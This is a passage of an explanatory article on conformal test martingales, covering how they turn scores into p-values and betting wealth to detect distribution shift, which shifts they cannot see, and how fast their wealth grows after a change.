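# Which distribution shifts a conformal martingale can detect

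## How a conformal martingale turns a data stream into evidence

A conformal martingale, or conformal test martingale, is a statistical procedure for monitoring a data stream for signs that the process generating it has changed. It processes observations one at a time and keeps a running number that starts at 1. This number rarely grows large while the process is stable, but may grow very fast after a change. The main use is in machine learning. For example, a model trained on a hospital's patients from last year predicts well as long as this year's patients resemble them, and the people who run the model want to know when they no longer do. Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman introduced the method in *Testing Exchangeability On-Line* (2003). They tried it on a well-known collection of scanned handwritten digits, and one of their martingales passed 10¹⁸. If the digits had been in random order,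 the probability of reaching a value that large would have been at most 10⁻¹⁸.

Each observation yields a score, and the score yields a p-value. An imaginary gambler bets on each p-value, and her wealth is the current value of the martingale. Each step uses only the output of the step before it, so later steps cannot recover information lost at an earlier one.

### Exchangeability

The gambler bets against the hypothesis that the data are exchangeable. A sequence of observations is exchangeable if every reordering of it is equally probable. Formally, for every permutation π of 1 to N, the sequence z_π(1), …, z_π(N) has the same joint distribution as z₁, …, z_N. A clinic's patient records are exchangeable if the same patients were equally likely to arrive in any order.

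Independent draws from one fixed distribution (independent and identically distributed, or IID) are always exchangeable, but exchangeable data need not be IID. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random, one landing heads 30% of the time and the other 70%, and flips it forever. Reordering a sequence of flips doesn't change its probability, so the flips are exchangeable. They are not independent, because early heads make it more likely that the 70% coin was chosen. By de Finetti's theorem, every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of IID sequences, as in this example, under mild conditions on the kind of data. For an infinite stream, a test of one hypothesis is therefore also a test of the other.

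Shuffling a finite dataset makes it exchangeable but does not make it IID, as Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) point out in *Retrain or not retrain*. The shuffled data can therefore serve as a control. In *Testing Randomness Online*, a review of the field, Vovk (2021) ran one conformal martingale on the 9,298 handwritten digits in their original order and then on a shuffled copy. The martingale ended at 4.71 × 10¹⁸ on the original order and 0.0142 on the shuffled copy.

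### From an observation to a p-value

An observation can be any kind of data, such as a picture, a patient's chart, or a wine's chemical measurements and quality rating. A score function turns each observation into one number. For a model that predicts wine quality, the score might be the true rating minus the predicted one, or the absolute value of that difference. For unlabeled pictures, it might be the distance to the most similar picture in the training data. The guarantee against false alarms holds even if the score measures nothing sensible, but detecting a shift requires a useful score.

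Next comes a ranking. If the scores so far are s₁, …, s_n, the conformal p-value of the newest one is

p_n = ( #{i ≤ n : s_i < s_n} + θ_n · #{i ≤ n : s_i = s_n} ) / n

where # counts the scores that fit the description and θ_n is a fresh random number, which the computer draws evenly from the interval between 0 and 1. The past observations whose scores enter the comparison make up the reference set.

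If the four past scores are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, the new score is 0.7, and the draw of θ is 0.5, then three past scores are below the new one. The count includes the new score, so one score equals 0.7. This gives p = (3 + 0.5)/5 = 0.7.

The random number θ matters even when there are no ties. The new score here is the fourth smallest of five, so its p-value lies between 0.6 and 0.8, and θ determines where. If the data are exchangeable and there are no ties, each of the five places has probability 1/5, and θ makes the p-value uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 instead of limited to five values. The first observation of a stream has no earlier ones to be compared with, so its p-value is θ₁, which is pure noise.

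That argument shows why a single p-value is uniform between 0 and 1 under exchangeability. Vovk and colleagues quote a stronger result from the textbook theory, that under exchangeability all the p-values are uniform and independent of one another. Knowing that the fifth score ranked high, for example, doesn't help predict where the sixth will rank. The theorem holds for every score function and every exchangeable distribution of the data, so nobody has to know or estimate the distribution.

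Papers rank the scores in different directions. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues, 2017), like some other papers, counts the scores above the new one, so a small p-value marks a strange observation. Reversing the ranking replaces p with 1 − p. A gambler who can bet on either small or large p-values does equally well with both rankings.

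### From a p-value to wealth

The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. Before each p-value arrives, she chooses a betting function f, which must be non-negative and average 1 over the interval from 0 to 1. When the p-value p arrives, her wealth is multiplied by f(p). Because f averages 1, the game is fair as long as the p-values are uniform, and because f is non-negative, she never goes into debt.

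The simplest useful choice is a straight line, f(p) = 1 + ε(p − 0.5). With ε = 1 she bets on high p-values, with ε = −1 she bets on low ones, and with ε = 0 she doesn't bet. In the example above, p = 0.7 and ε = 1 give a factor of 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. With ε = −1 the factor would have been 0.8. If she kept ε = 1, seventeen p-values of 0.7 in a row would take her capital from 1 to about 22.

The gambler does not know beforehand whether the p-values will tend to be high or low, but she can base each bet on the p-values so far. The Simple Jumper, the strategy that Vovk and colleagues use, splits the wealth equally among ε = −1, which bets on low p-values, ε = 0, which does not bet, and ε = 1, which bets on high ones. Before every round it takes 1% of each part and divides the sum equally among the three. If the first p-value is 0.7, the gains and losses cancel and the total stays at 1. If the second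 is also 0.7, more money is now on ε = 1, and the total rises to about 1.026. A long run of high p-values moves nearly all the money to ε = 1, but the 1% transfers keep a little on ε = −1 in case the p-values become low.

Betting functions need not be straight lines. Volkhonskiy and colleagues also use a step function, which multiplies the wealth by 1.5 for p-values below one half and by 0.5 for the rest. Vovk describes a gambler who sorts the past p-values into bins and bets in proportion to the counts. This approach rests on a result from gambling theory that if the p-values follow some density ρ, the bet that raises the logarithm of the wealth fastest on average is ρ itself. Choosing a good bet therefore means estimating the distribution of the next p-value well.

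In probability theory a martingale is a process whose expected next value, given its past, equals its present value. The gambler's wealth is one whenever the data are exchangeable. For non-negative martingales that start at 1, Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939, says that for any c > 1

P(the wealth ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c.

Under exchangeability, the wealth ever reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20, and ever reaches 100 with probability at most 1%. These bounds hold over all time, so the user can check the wealth after every observation without raising the probability of a false alarm above them. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level, repeated every morning, will eventually raise a false alarm. The bounds for several martingales can be added together. Vovk and colleagues suggest running three martingales side by side and retraining the model when any one of them passes 100,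 which keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm at 3% or less.

A game that is fair on average still loses money for most gamblers who play it long enough. With ε = 1 throughout, a p-value of 0.7 followed by one of 0.3 turns a starting capital of 1 into 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. This is why the gambler's capital on the shuffled digits ended at 0.0142 and not near 1.

The wealth can also be read as a measure of evidence without setting an alarm. Vovk uses a scale from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, on which a value above 100 is decisive evidence against exchangeability and a value below 1 supports exchangeability. Ville's inequality justifies the upper end of the scale. The lower end needs more care, because an unsuitable score or bet also reduces the wealth, as exchangeable data do.

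### Why the gambler may use only the p-values

Coin flips show why the gambler bets on the ranks of the observations rather than on the observations themselves. Suppose she bets on the flips, and each bet multiplies her money by a on heads and b on tails. Exchangeability leaves the bias of the coin open, so the bet must be fair for every probability q of heads, which means qa + (1 − q)b = 1 for all q between 0 and 1. Only a = b = 1 satisfies this, and then her money never changes. Past flips do not help her, because the equation must hold for every q whatever came before. If she also accepts bets that are worse than fair, a and b can be at most 1, so she can lose money but never gain any.

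Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021) prove a general result for binary sequences in *Testing exchangeability*. Suppose a non-negative process uses the full record of the data and, under every exchangeable distribution, is a martingale or falls on average. Then it can never rise, so it has no power against any alternative.

The p-values avoid this problem because their distribution under exchangeability is known exactly, whatever the coin's bias. However, they are uniform given the earlier p-values, but not given the earlier observations. Someone who knows that the past scores happened to be low also knows that the next one will probably rank high. The gambler therefore has to ignore the past observations and bet using only the ranks. For coin flips this is not quite enough, because, as Vovk notes, without the random tie-breaks she could work out the flips from the changes in her own wealth.

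*The power of forgetting in statistical hypothesis testing* (Vovk, 2024) is about this forgetting. Exchangeability is a hypothesis made up of many distributions, and the standard way to reject such a hypothesis is to reject each of them. That approach covers conformal testing in full only if the statistician is allowed to forget some of the data.

Ramdas and colleagues stress that the decision to stop may depend on the p-values but not on the raw data. An engineer who halts the monitoring because the incoming images look odd breaks this rule. The bound on the probability of ever reaching 20 still holds, since it covers every moment at once. But the wealth at the moment of stopping is no longer guaranteed to average at most 1, which makes it hard to interpret as a measure of evidence. Ramdas and colleagues built a different process, called an e-process, that uses the raw flips and permits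 any stopping rule. It is not a martingale, and they designed it mainly for sequences in which each flip depends on the one before.

The other drawback is that some changes can't be detected. If a change leaves the distribution of the scores as it was, then for independent observations the p-values stay uniform and independent, and no betting strategy can give evidence of the change. *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) and *Conformal Blindness* (2026) call such a change A-cryptic, where A denotes the score function. A plainer name is "score-preserving shift".

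### What stays fixed and what the procedure recomputes

In the original 2003 version, the score function has no separate training data. At each step it scores every observation against all the others seen so far, so old scores change as new data arrive. If the score is the distance to the nearest other patient, a new patient who closely resembles patient 3 lowers patient 3's score. Martingales of this type are called online martingales. The only condition their validity places on the score function is that reordering the data merely reorders the scores.

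Recomputing every score at each step is slow. Volkhonskiy and colleagues proposed inductive conformal martingales, which compute every score against one fixed training set. Old scores then never change, and a computer can score a batch of new observations in parallel. For a modern prediction model, it is nearly always more practical to train once, freeze the model, and score new data as it arrives. Freezing the model also makes the blind spots easier to describe, because a fixed score function always misses the same changes. With online scores, the blind spot changes over time, as Hallberg Szabadváry points out.

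Whether a martingale is online or inductive depends on its score function, not its reference set. In an inductive martingale the model stays fixed while the reference set usually grows, because each new score joins it after receiving its p-value. In the example, the sixth score is compared with 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7. *Conformal Test Martingales*, a tutorial from the Python package crepes, calls this arrangement semi-online.

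*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) mentions the alternative of a reference set that never grows. Data from after a change cannot enter a fixed set, but the theorem about independent p-values assumes a growing one. Suppose the fixed set holds the scores 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, and these happen to be low for the distribution they came from. Later scores will then tend to rank high although nothing has changed, and a betting strategy that adapts to this pattern will accumulate wealth and raise a false alarm. A larger fixed set reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, and Ville's inequality no longer applies as it stands.

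### The kinds of shift

So far "change" has meant any departure from exchangeability. In machine learning, an observation is usually a pair of inputs X and a label Y, and researchers classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution changes. Vovk (2020), in *Testing for concept shift online*, uses the example of a doctor who has to distinguish between a cold, flu and Covid-19. The label Y is the disease, and we can take X to be the patient's symptoms and age.

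| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The distribution of the inputs, P(X) | The probability of each label for given inputs | More young adults come in; for a given age and given symptoms, each disease is as probable as before |
| Label shift | The class frequencies, P(Y) | The inputs that go with each label | An epidemic makes flu more common; flu itself causes the same symptoms |
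| Concept shift | The probability of each label for given inputs, P(Y given X) | Possibly P(X) | The same symptoms in a child now point to a different disease, because a new strain hits children hard |
| Within-class shift | The inputs that go with a label, P(X given Y) | Possibly P(Y) | A new variant of Covid-19 causes different symptoms |

The term "concept shift" has two meanings in this literature. Prinster and colleagues use it for a change in P(Y given X), as in the table. Vovk uses it for a change in P(X given Y), labeled within-class shift in the table. His usage suits problems in which the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes its symptoms.

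The difference is substantive because the same event can fall under several headings. In a simplified version of the clinic, every patient has either flu or a cold, and the only symptom is fever. Fever occurs in 80% of flu cases and 10% of colds, and 20% of patients have flu. Then 24% of all patients have a fever, and two thirds of those have flu. Now an epidemic raises the share of flu to 50%, while the fever rate for each disease stays the same. Fever rises to 45% of patients, and 89% of those now have flu.

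In Vovk's terms this is a pure label shift, with no concept shift. In the other terminology it is a concept shift together with a change in the inputs, because both P(Y given X) and P(X) have changed. Both descriptions are correct. Suppose instead that flu is back at 20% of patients, but a new strain causes fever in only 40% of flu cases. This would be a within-class shift, and it would also lower the share of flu among feverish patients from two thirds to one half. So when a paper reports that its martingale detects or ignores concept shift, the reader needs to check which conditional distribution the term refers to.

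### Where a shift can be lost

A conformal martingale can detect one of these shifts only if the shift changes the scores, the betting function favors the p-values that result, and the reference set still contains some data from before the shift.

The score can discard all the information in the data. As Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) notes in *Betting on Moments*, a constant function is a valid score. With a constant score, all observations tie, the formula reduces to p = θ, and the gambler bets on the output of a random number generator. Scores used in practice are less extreme, but they can still miss some shifts. A score that ignores the labels cannot detect any change that leaves the inputs unchanged. One that measures only prediction errors may miss a change in the inputs if the model still predicts well, and whether this is a defect depends on what the user wants to detect.

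The bet can miss a change even when the score makes it visible in the p-values. Straight-line bets respond mainly to the average of the p-values. If the p-values alternate between 0.1 and 0.9 after a change, they are clearly neither independent nor uniform, but their average is still 0.5. A gambler using a straight-line bet with ε = 1 then multiplies her wealth by 0.6 × 1.4 = 0.84 on every pair. Hallberg Szabadváry proposes bets built on higher-degree polynomials for such cases. The quadratic one, f(p) = 1 + (6p² − 6p + 1), multiplies wealth by 1.46 at both 0.1 and 0.9, and so more than doubles it on every pair.

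The crepes tutorial simulates the opposite kind of case, in which the scores bunch together. In a sequence of 2,000 normally distributed scores, the standard deviation drops at some point from 1 to about 0.26, while the mean barely moves. At a threshold of 100, the Simple Jumper never raised an alarm with straight-line bets, but it did so around observation 875 with step-shaped bets on the same p-values. The Sleeper/Stayer strategy raised an alarm with both kinds of bet, at about observation 1,295 with straight lines and 852 with steps. This is a single simulated run, so the exact delays mean little, but the p-values were identical throughout and only the betting differed.

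The timing of the reference set can hide a shift. If the set keeps growing after a change, it absorbs scores from the new distribution, which gradually becomes the norm, and evidence stops accumulating. The reference set can also begin after the shift. In the wine experiment of Vovk and colleagues, the stream opened with about 1,100 white wines that the model had not trained on, followed by 1,599 red wines, and the martingales rose steeply soon after the first red wine. If the stream had contained only the red wines, in random order, it would have been exchangeable throughout. The model's predictions on them would have been just as bad, but no conformal martingale on that stream could have been expected to detect the problem.

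## Shifts that leave the distribution of the scores unchanged

Hallberg Szabadváry proves that no betting strategy can detect a shift that leaves the distribution of the scores unchanged. Suppose the observations z₁, z₂, … are independent, and each z_t has a distribution P_t that may change over time. A fixed function A turns each observation into a score. If A(z_t) has the same distribution for every t, the conformal p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

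The score s_t = A(z_t) depends on z_t alone, so independent observations have independent scores. By assumption the scores also share one distribution, so they are IID and therefore exchangeable. The formula for the p-value uses only the scores and the random numbers θ, so we can treat the scores as the data and apply the theorem about exchangeable data. The p-values are therefore independent and uniform.

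If a shift leaves the distribution of the scores unchanged, a conformal martingale is no more likely to grow than it would be without the shift. It may still raise an alarm, but only as often as it would have raised a false one. More data and better betting functions do not help it detect the shift.

The proposition can fail if the observations are not independent. Suppose each score stays close to the previous one, as a river's level does from day to day, but every score has the same marginal distribution. High ranks then tend to follow high ranks, and a betting strategy like the Simple Jumper can exploit that pattern.

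Hallberg Szabadváry also asserts the converse, that independent observations with uniform and independent p-values must have equal score distributions, but he gives no proof. The converse fails for very short streams. Suppose a stream has two normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviations 1 and 2. Each is equally likely to be the larger, so both p-values are uniform and independent although the distributions differ. In a long stream the difference becomes detectable, because scores with the wider spread land too often at the two ends of the ranking. The examples below need only the direction he proves.

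### Distributions that share a score distribution

For a distribution P and a score function A, Hallberg Szabadváry writes [P]_A for the set of all distributions under which the score has the same distribution as under P. A shift from P to any other member of this set is a score-preserving shift. The members may differ in every other way, including which observations produce a given score.

Suppose the score for the model that predicts wine quality is the absolute value of its error. Before the change, the model rates half the wines too high and half too low. Afterwards, it rates every wine too high, but its errors are just as large. The scores have the same distribution as before, so the martingale can't detect the change. The change would be easy to detect if the score were the signed error.

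The set [P]_A contains only P itself if the score function gives different observations different scores. Practical score functions give the same score to very many different observations. For example, a function that scores a small grayscale picture reduces 784 pixel values to one number. Most shifts change the distribution of the scores to some extent but also change the data in ways the scores don't reflect, so a conformal martingale can detect only part of the change.

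### A line of invisible shifts

*Conformal Blindness* gives an example in which the score is ideal for prediction. A forecaster predicts a numerical label Y from a numerical input X. She knows their exact joint distribution: both are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 1/2. Her score is the conditional density of Y given X, which is high when the label is probable for its input. This score ranks the candidate labels in the best possible way, so it gives the tightest predictions.

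The blind spot follows from the formula for that density. Given X = x, the label is normal with mean x/2 and variance 1 − (1/2)² = 3/4. The score is therefore

A(x, y) = c · exp( −(y − x/2)² / 1.5 )

where c is a constant. The data enter the formula only through the prediction error e = y − x/2.

Now let the mean of (X, Y) move from (0, 0) to (a, b), while the standard deviations and the correlation stay the same. The error is still normal with variance 3/4, but its mean becomes b − a/2. The scores keep their distribution if and only if this mean is zero, so (a, b) must lie on the line b = a/2. In general, the slope of this line is ρσ_Y/σ_X, where ρ is the correlation and σ_X and σ_Y are the standard deviations. This is the slope of the regression line of Y on X, so moving the mean along the regression line leaves the distribution of the scores unchanged.

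The point (20, 10) lies on the line, because 10 − 20/2 = 0. The point (2, 2) is off the line, and the average error there is 2 − 2/2 = 1, which is more than one standard deviation of the error (0.87). *Conformal Blindness* simulates a move to each point, with 10,000 observations before the change, 10,000 after it, and the Simple Jumper as the betting strategy. After the move to (2, 2), the wealth ended above 10²⁵⁵. The move to (20, 10) is about eight times as long, and the old and new observations formed two separate clouds, but the histogram of the p-values stayed almost perfectly flat and the wealth declined.

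The martingale also fails to detect shifts outside the line. The score depends only on the error, so its distribution stays the same under any pure covariate shift, in which the distribution of the inputs changes but the labels still equal x/2 plus the same noise. This is because the noise has the same spread at every x. If labels were noisier for large x, a shift towards large x would lower the typical density, and the martingale could detect it.

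The score also ignores the sign of the error. Hallberg Szabadváry uses this in a second Gaussian example, with correlation 0.8. He first moves the mean to (9, −2), and the martingale's wealth exceeds 10³⁰⁸, the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic. He then finds the distribution closest to this shifted one that keeps the old distribution of the scores. Its inputs are centered on 9, and the sizes of its errors are distributed as they were before the shift, but by his formula for the signs about 98% of the labels now fall below the prediction. On data from this distribution, the martingale behaves as it did before the shift.

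### Letters in place of digits

The formulas in these examples show exactly what the score leaves out. To test whether a shift can also leave the score distribution unchanged with real images, Hallberg Szabadváry trained a logistic regression classifier on the MNIST handwritten digits, where it reached 92.6% accuracy. His score was the highest probability the classifier assigned to any of the ten digits, which measures its confidence and doesn't use the true label.

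He compared a stream of digits, a stream of handwritten letters from the EMNIST collection, and a stream in which he replaced each digit with a letter on which the classifier was about equally confident. The Sleeper/Stayer martingale soon began to grow exponentially on the unselected letters, but on the selected letters it stayed as flat as on the digits.

The flat curve is not very surprising, because each selected letter has nearly the same score as the digit it replaced, so the p-values of the two streams are nearly the same. The experiment does show that ordinary handwriting contains enough letters with such scores, because a classifier trained only on digits is as confident about some letters as it is about digits. Since the scores match only approximately, the proposition also applies only approximately, and a much longer stream might have revealed a difference.

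The martingale quickly detected the switch from digits to letters when the letters were not selected, so a monitor of this kind should not be expected to miss a natural switch. The Gaussian line needs no selection, only a change in the inputs that the score was built to disregard. *Conformal Blindness* does not settle how common exact score-preserving shifts are, but suggests they may be rare or even impossible for flexible models such as random forests and neural networks. Hallberg Szabadváry warns that anyone who knows the score function could exploit its blind spot to get altered data past the monitor.

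### Whether invisible shifts do harm

*Conformal Blindness* also argues that score-preserving shifts are harmless for conformal prediction, the method for which researchers first developed conformal p-values. A conformal predictor outputs a set of labels for each input. It computes the p-value that the observation would have with each possible label and keeps the labels whose p-value is above some level, say 5%. The set therefore misses the true label exactly when that label's p-value is 5% or less.

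The gambler bets on this same p-value. If a shift leaves the p-values uniform, the martingale can't detect it, but the prediction sets still miss the true label 5% of the time, so the guarantee on the predictions holds. In the simulation, the prediction intervals also kept their average width after the move to (20, 10). On this view, a conformal martingale tests only for the breaks in exchangeability that damage the predictions, and the rest should go undetected.

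In the Gaussian example, the forecaster's 95% interval for Y before the change is x/2 ± 1.70. After the move to (20, 10), the interval at a typical input of 20 runs from 8.3 to 11.7 and still contains 95% of the labels. After the move to (2, 2), the errors center on 1, and the same intervals would contain only about 79% of the labels. The wealth grows after the second move, when the forecasts have gone wrong, and stays low after the first, when they are still right, which suits a forecaster who cares only about her intervals.

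The argument requires the monitored score to be the one that builds the prediction sets, which is not the case in the letters experiment. The monitored score was the highest of the classifier's ten probabilities. It is the same for every candidate label, so prediction sets built from it would contain either all ten digits or none. A useful set has to come from a score that depends on the candidate label, such as the probability the classifier gives to that label. No digit is correct for the selected letters, so every prediction is wrong and every set of digits misses the true label, yet the martingale stays flat.

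Even when the two scores coincide, a hidden shift that preserves coverage can do harm. In the example with correlation 0.8, the intervals 0.8x ± 1.18 still contain 95% of the labels after the shift. But nearly all the labels now lie in the lower half of their interval, so the midpoint, whose average error used to be zero, is now too high by about 0.48 on average. A hidden shift can also change which cases the sets miss. If a hospital's prediction sets used to miss 5% of the time in every age group, and now miss often for children and hardly ever for adults, the overall miss rate and the distribution of the scores may both be unchanged.

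The argument that shifts are harmless when they leave the score distribution unchanged therefore applies only if the user monitors the same score that builds the prediction sets and requires nothing more than that 95% of those sets are correct on average.

### Invisible to one score and invisible to every score

Whether a martingale can detect a shift depends on the score. If the forecaster had used X as the score, the scores would have jumped from around 0 to around 20 after the move to (20, 10), and the martingale would have detected the change easily.

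For independent observations, any change of distribution changes the distribution of some score. If the old and new distributions differ, some event is more probable under one than under the other. A score that equals 1 when that event occurs and 0 otherwise will change its distribution. But the user has to think of the event beforehand.

*Power and limitations of conformal martingales* (Vovk, 2019) studies how much a statistician can lose by using conformal martingales instead of any other test of exchangeability, for sequences of N zeros and ones. The statistician chooses in advance a set E of sequences that would count as evidence against exchangeability. Let ε be the highest probability that any exchangeable distribution gives to E. Vovk proves that some conformal martingale starting at 1 reaches at least 1/(Nε) whenever the data fall in E.

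A small example illustrates most of the proof. Suppose E consists of the single sequence 0000011111, and the score ranks ones above zeros. The first five observations tie, so their p-values depend only on random tie-breaking, and the gambler does not bet. The sixth observation is the only 1 among six, so its p-value must fall in the top sixth of the interval from 0 to 1. If the gambler bets all her money on that range, she multiplies it by 6. The seventh observation is one of two ones among seven, which gives a factor of 7/2. The last three factors are 8/3, 9/4 and 10/5, so her money grows by a factor of 252 in total.

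There are 252 ways to arrange five ones in ten places, and under exchangeability they are all equally probable. The sequence therefore has probability 1/252 given that it contains five ones, so a payoff of 252 is exactly fair. If E contains many sequences, the gambler divides her money among them. Vovk's bound is weaker by the factor N because he sums over the possible numbers of ones.

The result covers every departure from exchangeability in such sequences, including dependence between the flips, and it needs only one score. Vovk calls this score constant because its ranking of 0 and 1 never changes, not because all the observations tie. The result is consistent with the Gaussian line and the letters, because any score that separates the only two possible observations loses no information, so every change in the distribution of the observations changes the distribution of the scores.

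The proposition is also weak for ordinary purposes. With 1,000 flips and ε = 1%, Nε is 10 and the guarantee is vacuous. With ε at one in a million, the guaranteed wealth is 1,000, where the ideal would be a million. Vovk describes the accuracy as "far from meaningful in practice". In his longer treatment, *Testing randomness* (2020), he still limits his efficiency results to binary data with a finite horizon, and lists removing both limits as future work.

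For general data, *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) uses a score that gives distinct observations different numbers. For pairs of numbers between 0 and 1, such a score can interleave the decimals, so that (0.12, 0.34) becomes 0.1324. This loses no information, but it scatters similar observations across the ranking. After a change, the p-values may cluster in many separate places without tending to be high or low overall, so that a straight-line bet earns nothing.

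Their procedure therefore learns a new ranking as it goes. It divides the stream into short blocks and makes a histogram of each block's ranks when the block ends. For the next block, it reorders the ranking so that the most common positions come last, then bets on high ranks. The p-values remain uniform and independent under exchangeability because the reordering uses only earlier ranks, not the observations.

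This procedure provably detects every change for which the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution is from the old one, is positive and finite, provided the change comes late enough. If the change comes around observation N, the delay is about log N divided by the KL divergence, and for large N no procedure with the same control of false alarms can do better. So in principle one score function is enough to detect practically any change.

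However, "late enough" is impractically late. The theorem's formula for the number of bins gives the histogram a single bin until roughly observation 10¹¹¹. A histogram with one bin can't reorder anything, so on any real stream the procedure would bet on the original, scrambled ranking. A user could choose more bins and keep the guarantee against false alarms, but the theorem about speed would no longer apply. The simulations by Bhattacharyya and Ramdas use ordinary numbers in their natural order and don't test the learned ranking.

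They also show that the requirement of a late change is unavoidable. Suppose a detector, conformal or not, has at most a 1% probability of ever raising a false alarm, whatever the distribution. If the change comes after 50 observations, say, then there are changes that the detector catches with a probability barely above 1%, even if the monitoring never stops. Such a stream differs only in its first 50 observations from one that has followed the new distribution all along. If the change is small, 50 observations are too few to tell the two streams apart, and later data contain no further information about the old distribution.

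### Scores that the procedure recomputes

The proposition at the start of this section assumes a fixed score function, which inductive martingales have. The scores of an online martingale are not independent, and the shifts that leave their distribution unchanged depend on the earlier data in the stream. *Conformal Blindness* conjectures that it is harder for a shift to go undetected with online scores, because observations from after the change keep altering the scores, but it calls this idea speculative.

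The Gaussian examples suggest that detection depends on the shift. Suppose the score is the size of the error around a straight line that the procedure refits to all the data at each step. After the Gaussian moves from (0, 0) to (20, 10), the new points lie along the old line, so the refitted line is almost the same and the shift remains almost undetectable.

By contrast, the hidden shift that pushes labels below the prediction makes the refitted line drop towards the new points. Once the line passes through the middle of them, their errors have a standard deviation of about 0.36, compared with about 0.6 for the old points. The new observations then look more typical than the old ones, so their p-values bunch at one end and the martingale can grow.

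Recomputing the scores as observations arrive can also hide a recent shift. Suppose the score is the distance to the most similar other observation, and a stream of digits switches to letters. The first letter gets an unusually high score because there are only digits to compare it with. The thousandth can be compared with 999 other letters, so its score may be ordinary.

### Hiding a shift on purpose

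The blind spots of conformal martingales can be useful in training models. Models often rely on accidental features of their training data, such as the color of the table on which a robot practiced, and fail when those features change. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) proposes training a model to use features that don't show such changes. The training data stay in collection order, and a conformal martingale runs on the model's internal representation of each example. Training minimizes the usual loss plus a penalty for high wealth. If the wealth stays low, the representation contains little trace of whatever changed during data collection, and the hope is that the model will cope when the same thing changes more drastically.

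One experiment used handwritten digits in two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. Each image was colored red or green, and the color agreed with the label 90% of the time in the first half of the training data, 60% in the second half, and only 10% in the test data. Ordinary training produced a model that relied on color, and its accuracy fell sharply on the test data.

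With the penalty, the model did about as well as one trained by invariant risk minimization, an earlier method that requires knowing where in the data the change occurred. Majumdar also reports good results on a toy problem with two-dimensional inputs and a gradual change, and on a simulated robot placing a block in a bowl. The robot was trained on 300 demonstrations in three color schemes and tested on a fourth.

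This turns the harmlessness argument into a training method, with a similar weakness. The penalty makes the shift undetectable with one score, the distance from a representation to its nearest neighbor, but the representation may still encode the color in a way that a different score would reveal. Majumdar lists this as one way the method can fail, and suggests training the detector together with the model so that the score keeps adapting to whatever the representation still contains. He also notes that the training data may not vary in the respect that matters. In the robot experiment, only the green and blue components of the colors varied, so a model could learn to disregard those and still fail when the red component changes.

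## How much of a shift reaches the martingale

Most shifts change the distribution of the scores somewhat. How soon the wealth grows depends on how much of the shift the score preserves and how much of that the bet uses. One can calculate how much is lost at each step.

### The growth rate of the wealth

The wealth is a product of factors f(p), so its logarithm is a sum. The growth rate is the average increase of the logarithm per observation, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. At a growth rate of 0.1 nats, the wealth grows by about 10.5% per observation and reaches 20 after roughly 30 observations, because ln 20 is about 3.0.

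The KL divergence, written KL(A‖B), is the average of ln(A's probability / B's probability) over observations that come from A. It is zero if A and B are the same and positive otherwise. Suppose that after a change the p-values are independent and have density h between 0 and 1, and that the gambler uses the bet f every time. Her growth rate is

∫ h ln f = KL(h‖uniform) − KL(h‖f)

The first term on the right depends only on the p-values. The second is the growth lost by betting on the wrong density, and it is zero only if f = h. The best bet is therefore the density of the p-values, and the best growth rate is the divergence of that density from the uniform density.

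The gambler does not know h, but she can estimate it from the p-values. *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line* (Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues, 2012) shows that if the p-values settle into a stable distribution and her estimates of its density converge to the truth, her growth rate is eventually at least as high as that of any fixed bet. The proof uses the fact that KL(h‖f) is never negative. In a short run, having to learn h slows her growth, because her early bets rest on few p-values.

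### From the scores to the density of the p-values

If the reference set is large and comes from before the change, the p-value of a new score s is close to the fraction of the old distribution that lies below s. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show that if T observations precede the change, then for the first r observations after it the error is at most (2r + 1)/T plus the error from estimating the old distribution from T scores. With T = 10,000 and r = 100, the first term is 0.02 and the second is below 0.014 with 95% probability. If the reference set is small or includes many scores from after the change, the approximation is worse and the martingale usually grows more slowly.

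After the change, the density of the p-value at any value is therefore g₁(s)/g₀(s), where g₀ and g₁ are the densities of the score before and after the change and s is the score corresponding to that p-value. For example, p-values from 0.950 to 0.951 correspond to a range of scores that had probability 0.001 before the change. If the new distribution makes those scores three times as probable, the p-value lands in that range with probability 0.003, so its density there is 3.

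This ratio is the likelihood ratio of the scores and the ideal bet. The best growth rate is the average of the ratio's logarithm over new scores, which is KL(after‖before) for the distribution of the scores. For example, suppose the scores are normal with standard deviation 1 and their mean moves from 0 to 1. The ratio at score s is then exp(s − 0.5). A score of 1.645 has a p-value of 0.95 and multiplies the wealth by 3.1, while a score of −1.645 has a p-value of 0.05 and multiplies it by 0.12. The average of s − 0.5 over new scores is 0.5, so the growth rate is 0.5 nats per score.

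The size of the reference set also limits how much a single observation can increase the martingale. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) shows that the density of the t-th p-value, given the earlier ones, is constant on each of t equal intervals. The density therefore never exceeds t, and neither does the ideal bet. When t = 1,000, the ideal bet can raise the log of the martingale by at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, even if the new scores lie far outside the old range and the KL divergence is infinite.

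### What the score discards

Suppose a clinic's patients are 25% children, 50% adults of working age and 25% pensioners. After a change they are 50% children, 25% adults of working age and 25% pensioners. For the data themselves,

KL(after‖before) = 0.5 ln 2 + 0.25 ln 0.5 + 0.25 ln 1 ≈ 0.173 nats.

Now let the score be 1 for a child and 0 for anyone else. The share of ones rises from 25% to 50%, a KL divergence of 0.5 ln 2 + 0.5 ln(2/3) ≈ 0.144 nats. Random tie-breaking does not change this number.

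The missing 0.029 nats come from the patients who score 0. Two thirds of them used to be of working age, and now half are. If the gambler could tell which of them are of working age, she would gain another 0.059 nats on average from each patient who scores 0. Half of the new patients do, so this comes to 0.029 nats per new patient.

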